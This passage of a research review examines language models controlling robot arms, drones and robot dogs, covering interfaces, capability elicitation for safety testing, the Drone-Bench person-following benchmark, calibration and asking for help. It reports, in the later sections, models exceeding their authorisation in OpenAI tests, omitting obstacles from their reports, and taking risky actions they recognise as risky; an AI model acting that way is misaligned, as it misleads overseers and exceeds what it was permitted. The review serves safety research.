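FAEA never inserted a peg into a hole in five trials, although it had the exact positions of both. The failure looks more like a limit of that model and its commands than what Tsui and colleagues suggest, a fundamental mismatch between reasoning that takes seconds and precise control that takes milliseconds. A peg doesn't move while the model reasons, and Claude Opus 5 has since inserted one in every trial of a similar test.

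### What the model knows about its commands

*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to FAEA. It gives the model camera images and a short list of named steps, such as forward, down or close the gripper. Ordinary code carries out these steps, moving the arm 4 cm at a time, or 2 cm once the target is in the wrist camera's view. The model also receives the gripper's height, a record of its recent actions and an alert when the gripper has closed on nothing, which comes from a separate check. With this help, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a real arm to put objects on a plate or in a bowl in 89 of 100 attempts.

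Moving to a second arm with fewer joints required new conversion code but no change to the model. On the five tasks with a plate, the model succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts with one arm and 45 of 50 with the other. The conversion code also set the precision, and cutting the step size from 2 cm to 1 cm raised success at stacking blocks and inserting pegs from 60% to 82%.

Chen and colleagues then varied only what the model knew about the six commands for moving the gripper. Replacing the names with arbitrary symbols made little difference as long as a written note explained what each symbol did. When they removed the note as well, the model had to try the symbols and work out their effects from the images. It succeeded in 1 of 20 episodes and identified only 23.3% of the effects correctly. Guessing among six directions would get about 17% right, so the model learned very little from trying the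 symbols.

The model therefore showed almost all of its ability with this arm only when a few lines of text explained what each command did. It couldn't work that out by watching. Newer models do discover unexplained controls in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but there a command visibly changes cells on a grid, which is easier to interpret than a gripper moving 2 cm in a camera image.

A correct description of a direction can become wrong when the camera's viewpoint changes. Show Lab's *Show-Harness VLMs*, the documentation for small models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, defines every direction from an overhead camera that faces one of the arms. The other arm's camera looks outwards from the robot, so users must swap "forward" and "back". If they forget, the robot moves the wrong way and the system gives no error message. A tester who missed this instruction could easily conclude that the model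 was incompetent.

Xie, Conway and colleagues (2025), in *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling*, measured how much such conventions matter. They drew coloured arrows for the *x*, *y* and *z* axes on images from a robot's head and wrist cameras, and asked Gemini 2.0 Flash what forces to apply. With axes fixed to the room, the model earned 51.3% of the available credit over 40 attempts. With axes fixed to the wrist, it earned 18.8%. It estimated the amount of force about equally well in both versions, but the share of correct directions fell from 80% to 32.5% with the wrist axes.

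In *RACAS*, Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could control very different robots from plain descriptions. The robots were a wheeled robot, an underwater vehicle and an experimental limb with four joints, which was too new for the models to have read about. One model describes the camera images, another chooses from four to nine named actions, and a third keeps a written memory. To move the system to another robot, the team rewrote the descriptions of the robot, its actions and the task, but left the program unchanged.

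RACAS completed its task on each robot. On the limb, it took an average of 9.6 actions to bring a fire extinguisher into view, compared with 22.1 for random actions, even though the random runs stopped after 25. But the tasks only involved finding an object or moving close to it. The team had also wrapped each robot's controls in simple commands such as "forward" and "rotate left", and limited the underwater vehicle to three of its six kinds of movement. As a result, the model had to solve much the same problem each time, even though the robots' bodies were radically different.

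### Asking for forces instead of positions

Xie and colleagues had the model choose forces because some tasks depend on how hard the robot pushes. For example, a gripper that follows a slightly wrong path when opening a hinged lid will slip off the lid or strain it, but a robot controlled by force can give way. The model first estimates the object's mass and friction, then calculates a push, a twist and how long to apply them.

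Asking for forces instead of positions raised the score from 41.3% to 51.3%. With 40 attempts for each method, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could explain it. The better method also varied by task. Asking for forces earned credit for 6.5 out of 10 attempts at pushing a 9 kg office chair, compared with 3 for positions, but positions did better at pushing a bottle 10 cm across a table, with 7 against 5.

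The bottle result probably arises because the distance a pushed object slides is sensitive to friction. Suppose a bottle weighs 0.5 kg and the friction coefficient is 0.3, so friction resists with 0.3 × 0.5 × 9.8 = 1.47 newtons. A push of 2 newtons leaves 0.53 newtons to accelerate the bottle, which moves 10 cm in 0.43 seconds. If the coefficient is really 0.35, only 0.285 newtons are left, and the same push moves the bottle about 5 cm in that time. A gripper set to move 10 cm pushes as hard as it needs to, so the error in friction doesn't matter.

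Force commands are a better choice when success depends on contact, and position commands are better when it depends on the final location. An interface that offers only one kind of command will make the same model look weak at some tasks and capable at others.

### Whether coding agents can already control robots

Hu and colleagues conclude that a coding or computer-use agent is, in a sense, "secretly a robot-control agent". Their best evidence is that Astra, a general model with no robot-specific fine-tuning, reached 93% without VIA by specifying where the gripper should go. The claim needs more qualification for the older models. Opus 4.8 could recognise the objects and plan the task, but could rarely turn what it saw into an accurate position without the interface's measurements and previews.

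In all these systems, the model understands the goal, orders the steps, chooses where to grasp and responds to failures. The interface provides some mix of measurements, a fixed set of directions and a chance to rehearse. Even in the version of VIA without the interface, software turns the model's choices into joint movements, so the ability the agents already have is deciding what a gripper should do next.

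Several kinds of control still aren't possible this way. Hu and colleagues rule out catching a ball and other tasks in which the scene changes while the model computes its next action. RACAS, for example, takes 5 to 10 seconds per action. A preview can't solve this, because the scene it shows would be out of date. It also shows only where the gripper will be. The model still has to learn by touching the object whether a lid will slip or a cloth will fold.

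Bodies with many joints pose a separate difficulty. A VIA waypoint for an arm consists of a position, an orientation and an open or closed gripper, which a model can judge from a picture. The pose of a humanoid with 29 joints can't be described so simply, and the humanoid must keep its balance between commands. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Endowing GPT-4 with a Humanoid Body* by having the general model set a movement's parameters and a separate motion generator produce the movement. Chen and colleagues have tested Show-Harness mainly on arms with two-jawed grippers and leave humanoids and dexterous hands to future work.

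### When only the interface changes

Developers often test a model for dangerous abilities shortly before they release it. If a developer had tested Opus 4.8 on Hu and colleagues' six tasks with direct commands, the model would have scored 7%, and the developer might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't operate a robot arm. VIA would later have raised the score to 65% without any change to the model, so no new release would have prompted another test.

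*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes the general point that better harnesses or training methods could make a model with public weights much more dangerous over time, and that its developer can't anticipate everything the research community will try. It suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests periodically as methods advance.

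A fixed safety margin would be a poor substitute. On the same six tasks, VIA added 7 points for one model and 62 for another, so measuring the gap on an old model is little help in predicting the gap for a new one. The results do support another of AISI's suggestions, that elicitation experiments may help to forecast what future models can do. A later model may be able to do with almost no interface what a current one can do only with an elaborate one. Fable 5 reached 85% with VIA's help, and Astra then exceeded that without it.

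Smaller models may also catch up. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on 164 demonstrations, using a few hours of computing on graphics processors. It then succeeded in 86 of 100 attempts at tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 89. Some of the objects were absent from its training, but the demonstrations covered the same kind of task on the same arms. Because the fine-tuning partly taught the model the task, the result doesn't show how much it could do before.

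Testers can also overestimate a model's ability. If an interface reads exact positions from a simulator, the score overstates what the same model could do in a real kitchen. AISI recommends relating elicitation to the skills and resources of the people who might misuse a model. For a robot, that means reporting how much work the interface took and what equipment it required. RACAS needs a few text files for each new robot, VIA needs custom tools and depth cameras, and FAEA needs information that no sensor in a real room provides.

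## Confident action on a mistaken picture of the world

Outside a simulator, a model or a program it has written must build its own picture of the surroundings, and every later step relies on that picture. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest path on a map. If the map is wrong, the planner still returns a path, and that path looks as reliable as one from a correct map.

Suppose a planner's paths work 99% of the time when the map is correct, and there is an 80% chance that the map is right about a doorway on the path. If the path always fails when the doorway isn't there, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. A model that uses the planner's record but doesn't account for map errors will estimate 99%.

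Written reasoning can make a mistake persist in the same way. Once a model has written that a bin is out of the way, that sentence becomes part of its input, and the model can treat it as a fact in the next step. Such text can strongly influence what the model does. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, and the model's action followed it. A person checking the log may miss the error too, because a sensible inference reads the same whether its premise is true or false.

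### Project Pilot and Drone-Bench

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs published *Project Pilot*, a test of whether AI models can make a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. In the accompanying benchmark, Drone-Bench, the models write the drone's software, because steering it move by move would be too slow to follow anyone. Andon Labs divided the job into five sub-tasks and reproduced each one in simulation, so it could test models repeatedly without flying the drone.

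| Sub-task | What the model's program must do | Best result against the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and slice it into a flat map of obstacles | About 47% |
| Localisation | Find the drone's place on the map by matching its view to video frames with known positions | Reached |
| Navigation | Plan a path between rooms and fly it, using localisation to correct for imprecise controls | Reached |
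| Detection | Find the person in the drone's video, given a reference photo of their face | Reached |
| Following | Keep the person in the centre of the view and at a steady distance | Reached |

Andon Labs' staff, who are AI specialists but not full-time roboticists, set the baseline by working with coding agents to write an algorithm for each sub-task. Together, these algorithms completed the whole job on a real drone. A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as the team's. A pass therefore means matching one competent team's reasonable effort, and a better team could set a higher baseline.

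Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every sub-task. Fable 5 did best, and on the real drone it kept closer to the person it was following than the baseline algorithm did. But it couldn't fly the drone from one room to another. In one flight, it confidently sent the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

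### From a bad map to a wall

Anthropic and Andon Labs attribute the navigation failure to errors in reconstruction that grew worse in localisation and navigation. A constructed example shows how an error can travel down that chain:

1. **Reconstruction.** The program looks for the same point in several video frames and calculates where it must be. A plain white wall has few points to match, so the 3D model has a hole there. On the flat map, the hole is a gap in the wall, just like a doorway.
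2. **Localisation.** The program compares the drone's view with earlier frames to find its position. If reconstruction put those frames in the wrong place, the estimated position is wrong as well. If it put them in the right place, the program can guide the drone very accurately to the false doorway.
3. **Navigation.** The real door is 8 metres away and the false one 3 metres away. The planner looks for a short route, so it chooses the false one.

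The third step makes some errors much worse than others. A drone usually just takes a detour if its map shows a wall where there is an opening. But if the map shows an opening where there is a wall, the planner may well send the drone toward the wall because that route appears shorter.

The separate sub-task scores can't show this. Drone-Bench's localisation test supplies video frames with known positions, so a good score shows that a program works with correct data. In a real flight, the program has to use the output of the reconstruction step, including any errors.

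Fable 5 did check some of its work. It used the grout lines on a tiled floor to estimate the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees. That is impressive, although at 5 metres a four-degree error shifts a point up or down by 35 cm. For the next task, the model built a simple simulation of what it thought the environment looked like and tested its program there. The simulation differed from the real test environment but helped the model catch some easy bugs. However, testing in a simulation built from the model's own beliefs cannot expose mistakes in those beliefs.

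A fresh check of the surroundings can stop a model from acting on a mistaken map. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project in which a separate program estimates distances from every camera picture and blocks any move that would end within 35 cm of something it has detected. The program doesn't depend on the map, but its distances are also estimates from a single image and could be wrong.

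### Best runs and average runs

The table above reports the best of ten simulated runs. On average, even Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks. Across the models tested, average performance was about six months behind the best runs, so Fable 5's average roughly matched the best single runs from the beginning of 2026.

A program that passes 20% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten runs, so a chart of best runs can show a model at the baseline even though it usually fails.

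The remaining gap in the benchmark, reconstruction, soon closed. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reported on 21 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating the human-AI baseline on all five sub-tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs had expected something like this because reconstruction was the only gap left. But passing five separate tests doesn't prove that the programs work when each depends on the one before. The tests also covered only one office floor plan, with slow flight, few people and no outdoor crowds.

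### The glass door and the bin

The robot-dog runs by Berman and colleagues include two cases of confident action on a false belief. In the first, Grok 4.1 Fast charged at a glass door because it had mistaken the table's reflection for the table. Repeatedly checking the distance lets a robot recover from a wrong stride length, but it would not have helped here, because a reflected object appears as far behind the glass as it really stands in front. If the glass was 2 metres ahead of the robot and the table was 7.6 metres behind the robot, the table would have appeared 11.6 metres ahead. After the robot had walked one metre, the table would have appeared 10.6 metres ahead, exactly as a real table would, so the feedback would have supported the mistake until the robot hit the glass.

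Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the bin that the robot dragged, but confidently and wrongly inferred from the crosshair that the bin was out of the way. The model had reasoned in much the same way when it correctly straightened the robot's path along a hallway, so someone reading its reasoning would have had little warning that its conclusion about the bin was wrong.

In another run, a coloured overlay on the camera image showed estimated distances. At a corridor turn with some plants and a water cooler in the way, the model turned the robot towards the obstacles instead of the open space, even though its reasoning often covered what the colours meant.

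These are single observations, so they don't establish how often such mistakes happen, but they show that the mistakes happen outside simulation and that a model may make them without any sign of doubt.

### Calling an action dangerous and then taking it

A model can also know that a type of action is dangerous and fail to recognise a case of it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025 on software tasks. They used an environment called ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools, so a bad command does no real damage. From earlier runs they collected 328 records in which an agent had done something risky, and they turned each record into three tests:

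- **Knowledge.** The model reads a general description, such as an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted files without checking whether they were important. It must say whether this is risky.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record, with the user's request and every action and result, and answers the same question.
- **Execution.** The model takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do next. It passes if a separate evaluator model gives its actions the highest safety score.

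The table shows the percentage of tests passed by six of the models, and the average for all nine.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5 | 77.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4 | 99.4 | 60.4 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 |
| Average of all nine | 99.3 | 78.2 | 13.3 |

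The gap is large, but the test design exaggerates it. Every case in the first two tests is risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The general descriptions also reveal the mistake, for example by mentioning that an agent deleted files without checking them. An agent in the middle of the task has no such hint and must notice that it has assumed the files are unimportant.

By contrast, Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which an agent had already acted riskily, so the 13.3% is a poor guide to how often these models acted safely in ordinary work.

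Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's execution score from 18.3% to 55.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6% to 69.2%. This suggests that the models had much of the relevant knowledge but weren't applying it, although detailed guidelines also tell a model what to do. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers did most of their safety training on conversations, and that what models learned there didn't fully carry over to using tools.

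They also argue that more capable models won't necessarily close the gap. They found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a model's general ability and the gap between its identification and execution scores. They tested only nine models, though, so they could easily have missed a strong relationship.

More recently, OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a different kind of risky action, and OpenAI was testing its own models, but the result shows that behaviour can improve greatly from one model to the next.

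### Physical hazards

Benchmarks of physical safety also measure different abilities. In ASIMOV, by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), a model judges whether an action in a given scene is acceptable. The best set-up agreed with people 84.3% of the time. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives simulated household agents dangerous orders. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. The two tests used different models and scenes, so these figures don't show how much any one model's judgement differs from its behaviour. Both sets of results are also old as of late 2026.

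A model that refused every harmful instruction could still cause an accident. Opus 4.6, for example, hit the bin without being told to. Tests that record collisions are more relevant here, and their results vary widely. In *HumanCLAW*, parts of the simulated bodies other than the feet were touching something in at least a third of steps, whereas the newer models that Artificial Analysis tested never moved a package on the way to their goal. However, those newer models had practised the task, and better avoidance in a walking test is little evidence of how safely a model would act around hot pans or people.

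### Obstacles missing from the report

A model can also pass a mistaken picture to the people who rely on its reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

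Suppose a model planning a robot's route through a warehouse can't open the latest floor plan, so it uses last month's. If it reports only that the route is ready, the person reviewing the route may approve it in the mistaken belief that the floor plan was current, even if the model didn't intend to mislead anyone. Reporting the substitution would let that person check what has changed.

The most common false report from a model controlling a moving body is probably that the task is finished. The *HumanCLAW* models often declared arrival too early, and *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but failed to follow the required protocol or end the task properly. Gorpynich's drone software deals with this by having a separate program compare the camera picture with the target before accepting Claude's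 claim to have found it.

### Weak control and partial competence

Some people take comfort from how badly models still control machines, since a model that can't get a drone through a doorway can't follow anyone through a building. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds before each movement and is far too large to run on board a robot. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher he interviewed, doesn't expect it to take over robotics, because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* points out further obstacles to military use: an enemy can jam a drone's link to outside computers, and models small enough to run on the drone have narrower abilities.

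This argument works better for deliberate misuse, where the model has to succeed to do harm, than for accidents, which need only access and a mistake. Opus 4.6, for example, was a slow controller and still walked the robot into the bin. Slow models can also write fast programs. In Drone-Bench, the model reasons before take-off, so its response time doesn't limit the drone in flight. The protection also may not last, since GPT-6 Astra passed the reconstruction test within months of Fable 5's failure.

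The opposing view is that partial competence is the most dangerous stage, because people give a model access when it usually works but is not yet reliable. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost" once models pass thresholds like their baseline. They compare robots with coding agents, whose users at first approved nearly every action but within months let them do long tasks with little intervention. The invented figures below illustrate how the danger could peak at intermediate competence.

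| Stage | Tasks per week | Failure rate | Share of tasks nobody watches | Unwatched failures per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 10 | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Partly competent | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| Reliable | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 10 |

The peak depends on people relaxing supervision faster than failures become rare. If they watched every task in the middle row, there would be no unwatched failures, although a person watching can't always stop a robot in time. So this is mainly a claim about how owners and developers behave, and the comparison with coding is only an analogy. If anything, the analogy understates the danger of robots, since an injury can't be undone the way deleted code can usually be restored.

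Models have clearly reached the middle stage on some tasks. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing the toy piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Someone who watched only the first three tasks could easily trust the model with too much.

The number of tasks at this stage is also growing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November. A system that succeeds 80% of the time makes a convincing demonstration but still fails one attempt in five.

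For accidents, the second view is more convincing. Drone-Bench gives a rough idea of the timing. A developer who granted access when a model's best run first matched the baseline would have done so about six months before a typical run matched it. Even a typical run that matched the baseline would not show that the drone rarely hits things, because the baseline measures only skill at the task.

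## Deciding when to act, defer or ask for help

A robot that fails one attempt in five can still be useful if it hands the risky attempts to a person. To do that, it needs an estimate of its chance of success and a rule for how high the estimate must be before it acts alone.

### When asking is cheaper

Suppose asking for help costs *c*, a mistake costs *L*, and a person who helps always completes the task. If the robot's chance of success is *p*, acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is cheaper than asking only when

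p > 1 − c/L

Suppose an interruption counts as a loss of 1 and a broken dish as a loss of 50. Acting without asking is then better only if the chance of success is above 98%. If a model's estimated chance of success is 99%, it will act, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. But if it actually succeeds 85% of the time, the expected loss is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, far more than the loss from asking.

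The confidence a model needs before acting without help depends heavily on the stakes. This threshold is 0.5 if a mistake is twice as bad as asking for help, and 0.999 if it is 1,000 times as bad. An unreliable helper lowers the threshold to 1 − c/L − h, where c is the loss from asking, L is the loss from a mistake and *h* is the probability that the helper fails. For example, a person who gets 5% of tasks wrong lowers it from 0.98 to 0.93.

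Verifying that a robot meets a high success threshold takes many trials. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 150 attempts in a row, so a developer needs about 150 straight successes before concluding that the true rate is higher. For a 99.9% threshold, the developer needs about 3,000. No developer has such a record for a body that a model has only just started to control.

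### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds:

P(success | stated confidence = q) = q, for every q

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system's confidence is from its actual success rate. Researchers group attempts by confidence, calculate the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the attempts. The table shows an invented example with 200 attempts.

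| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gap | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.070 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Although the ECE is only 0.085, with the costs above the robot would act alone on the first 100 attempts, and its 15 failures would cost 750. Asking for help on the other 100 would add 100, for a total of 850. If the system reported 0.85 for the first group, the robot would ask every time, at a total cost of 200.

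A system can also have a low ECE when its confidence doesn't help predict which attempts will fail. If it reported 0.77, the overall success rate, for every attempt, its ECE would be zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure had lower confidence than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A system that always reported 0.77 would score 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The system in the table scores 0.64.

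Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in practice in *VLAConf*, which tested the robot model π0.5. Always reporting the average success rate gave an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.5. Their own method had a higher ECE, 0.062, but its AUROC of 0.876 meant it was far better at picking out the attempts that would fail.

### Confidence in a command

A model's calibration on questions may not carry over to its actions. An answer is right or wrong as soon as the model writes it, but a command succeeds only if the body does what the model expected. A model can be well calibrated about which bowls are microwave-safe but have no basis for judging whether an unfamiliar gripper will hold one.

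The probability that a vision-language-action model (VLA) gives an action token estimates how likely that token is to appear in a demonstration. The same token can move two robots' grippers by different distances. If the images from the two robots look alike, the model will give the token the same probability on both, even if one gripper then hits the table.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether these probabilities still predict success on familiar robots. They took four VLAs fine-tuned on simulated LIBERO tasks and averaged the probabilities of the tokens each model chose before its first movement. Each result in the table comes from 500 attempts. The longer tasks include putting a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket.

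| Model | Success, single objects | ECE | Success, longer tasks | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 88.0% | 0.060 | 53.2% | 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 93.6% | 0.046 | 77.2% | 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 0.082 | 93.2% | 0.134 |
| NORA | 96.0% | 0.210 | 67.4% | 0.184 |

OpenVLA succeeded in only about half of the longer tasks. If it was overconfident throughout them, its average confidence was about 91%. NORA was mostly underconfident on single-object tasks. It succeeded so often that overconfidence could account for at most 0.04 of its calibration error, so at least 0.17 came from underconfidence. Under the cost rule, OpenVLA would act when it should ask for help, and NORA would interrupt people unnecessarily.

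OpenVLA's calibration improved sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse. A policy that has knocked over a bottle can still assign a high probability to its next movement, even though the task can no longer succeed.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how well OpenVLA's confidence separated successes from failures on the longer tasks. When confidence was taken from the least certain part of each action, the AUROC was 0.449, no better than guessing. Given both results, OpenVLA's raw confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help, even on tasks it was trained on.

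### Repairing the signal

Zollo and Zemel tried two lightweight corrections. One averages the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot follows only the original. This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053 on one set of tasks. The other builds on Platt scaling, which fits a curve that maps the model's confidence to its observed success rate. They fitted a separate curve for each part of the action, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper, because ECE was up to twice as high for some parts as for others. In some cases, this gave an ECE almost 20% lower than a single curve did.

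Godwin instead trained OpenVLA to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones. The AUROC rose to 0.739, but task success fell from 58% to 55%. The drop could be due to chance, but the training does change the controller as well as its confidence. A small classifier using the unmodified model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.644 without changing the model's behaviour. The test was too small to establish that Godwin's method was better.

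Another approach updates the confidence estimate during the attempt. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that the ideal confidence is the policy's value function, the same kind of quantity that SayCan used to choose skills. They trained the confidence estimates by moving each one towards the next. For example, if confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when a gripper closes on nothing, training lowers the earlier estimate for similar situations. With this training, even a VLA's action probabilities gave competitive results.

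Huang and colleagues' method also works with VLAs that produce continuous movements and so have no token probabilities. It measures how closely the model's internal activations resemble those from successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task, then converts this similarity into a probability of success. Huang and colleagues needed records of both successes and failures to do the conversion, and they fitted a new curve for each set of altered tasks. A developer would presumably have to let a robot with a new body fail several times before the method could estimate its chance of success.

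They also tested whether the signal was good enough to use for deciding when to hand over control. On its own, π0.5 completed 88.7% of 300 simulated attempts. When an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of attempts that looked riskiest, success rose to 94.7%. When the expert took over in a random 9% of attempts instead, success was only 89.7%.

The 30 handovers produced 18 extra successes, so they were worthwhile if a failure was more than about 1.7 times as bad as a handover. With handovers in 30% of attempts, success was only 92.0%, and a failure would have to be nine times as bad as a handover. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues selected the riskiest attempts using recordings of complete attempts, which a robot would not have while acting.

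### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It accepts that a model's probabilities may be wrong and uses past cases to decide how many options to keep open. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots with a system called KnowNo:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and an instruction, then writes four possible next actions. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
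2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records the probability of each letter.
3. Before the robot starts work, researchers do this for a calibration set of 400 scenarios and label the right option in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. They sort the scores from low to high. For a target of 85%, the threshold is the 341st score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341.
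5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 minus the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. Someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.08, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

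The procedure guarantees that the right option is among those kept in at least 85% of new scenarios, on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, but the procedure then keeps more options. On tasks for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of scenarios with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

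With PaLM 2 and human help, the robot had the right plan in 87% of the kitchen scenarios but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it had the right plan in 62% and completed 51%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and assumes that the robot can carry it out, that the description of the scene is accurate and that people answer correctly.

The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so the 85% is not the *p* in the cost rule. In the kitchen test, the robot acted without help in about 33 of every 100 scenarios, and 13 of every 100 plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from scenarios where it acted without help, only 61% of its plans in those scenarios would have been right. That would still satisfy the guarantee, though a person might take the guarantee to mean that the robot is right 85% of the time when it acts without help.

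### Why a new body breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new robot arm can violate this assumption. It may be unable to reach a bowl, so the right action is now to move the base first, or its gripper may drop things that the old one held. The threshold from calibration stays the same, and the robot gives no sign that its guarantee no longer applies.

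*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* makes the general point that coverage falls when new cases come from a harder group. Suppose 300 of the 400 calibration scenarios are easy and 100 are hard, and the threshold excludes the right option in 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The average error is 15%, matching the target. If the robot moves to a kitchen where every scenario is hard, the error doubles to 30%.

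Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new setting, which helps only if such cases exist. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a robust version that sets a stricter bound, so that the guarantee holds for any change up to a stated size. A system like KnowNo would then ask more questions, and someone would still have to know how big a change the new body is. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled new data to estimate how much coverage is lost. That could suit a new robot, which can collect images before anyone has labelled the right actions.

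*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAFE, a failure detector that reads a VLA's activations during an attempt and uses conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alarm. To prepare the detector for change, *SAFECAST* adds attempts with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to both its training and calibration data.

This improved SAFE's detection in simulation and on a real Franka arm, though not always to a useful level. On the real arm with π0, the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because so many attempts failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. The tests varied the objects, lighting, instructions and starting positions, but not the robot's body.

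### Language models as supervisors

A robot can also defer to another model. Berman and colleagues put language models in charge of a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement of a simulated arm. The language model could accept, edit or replace each proposal. The researchers counted a proposal as followed only if the language model passed on all seven numbers unchanged, so even a tiny correction counted as a departure.

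No supervised system did as well as the VLA alone on the 40 familiar tasks. Claude models generally followed MolmoAct more often than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed it most. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse than those two because it too often overrode MolmoAct proposals that would have worked.

The team then created three new tasks in familiar scenes and gave each model 36 attempts. MolmoAct failed all three tasks in baseline tests. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4 kept following MolmoAct fairly closely. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 followed it much less, apparently because they recognised that it was failing, but they could rarely fix the problem. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the tasks.

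The same pattern of intervention can do harm in one setting and good in the other. Suppose a supervisor rejects 80% of a policy's wrong proposals and 20% of its right ones, and the supervisor's replacements are right 60% of the time. The table shows the results for 100 proposals.

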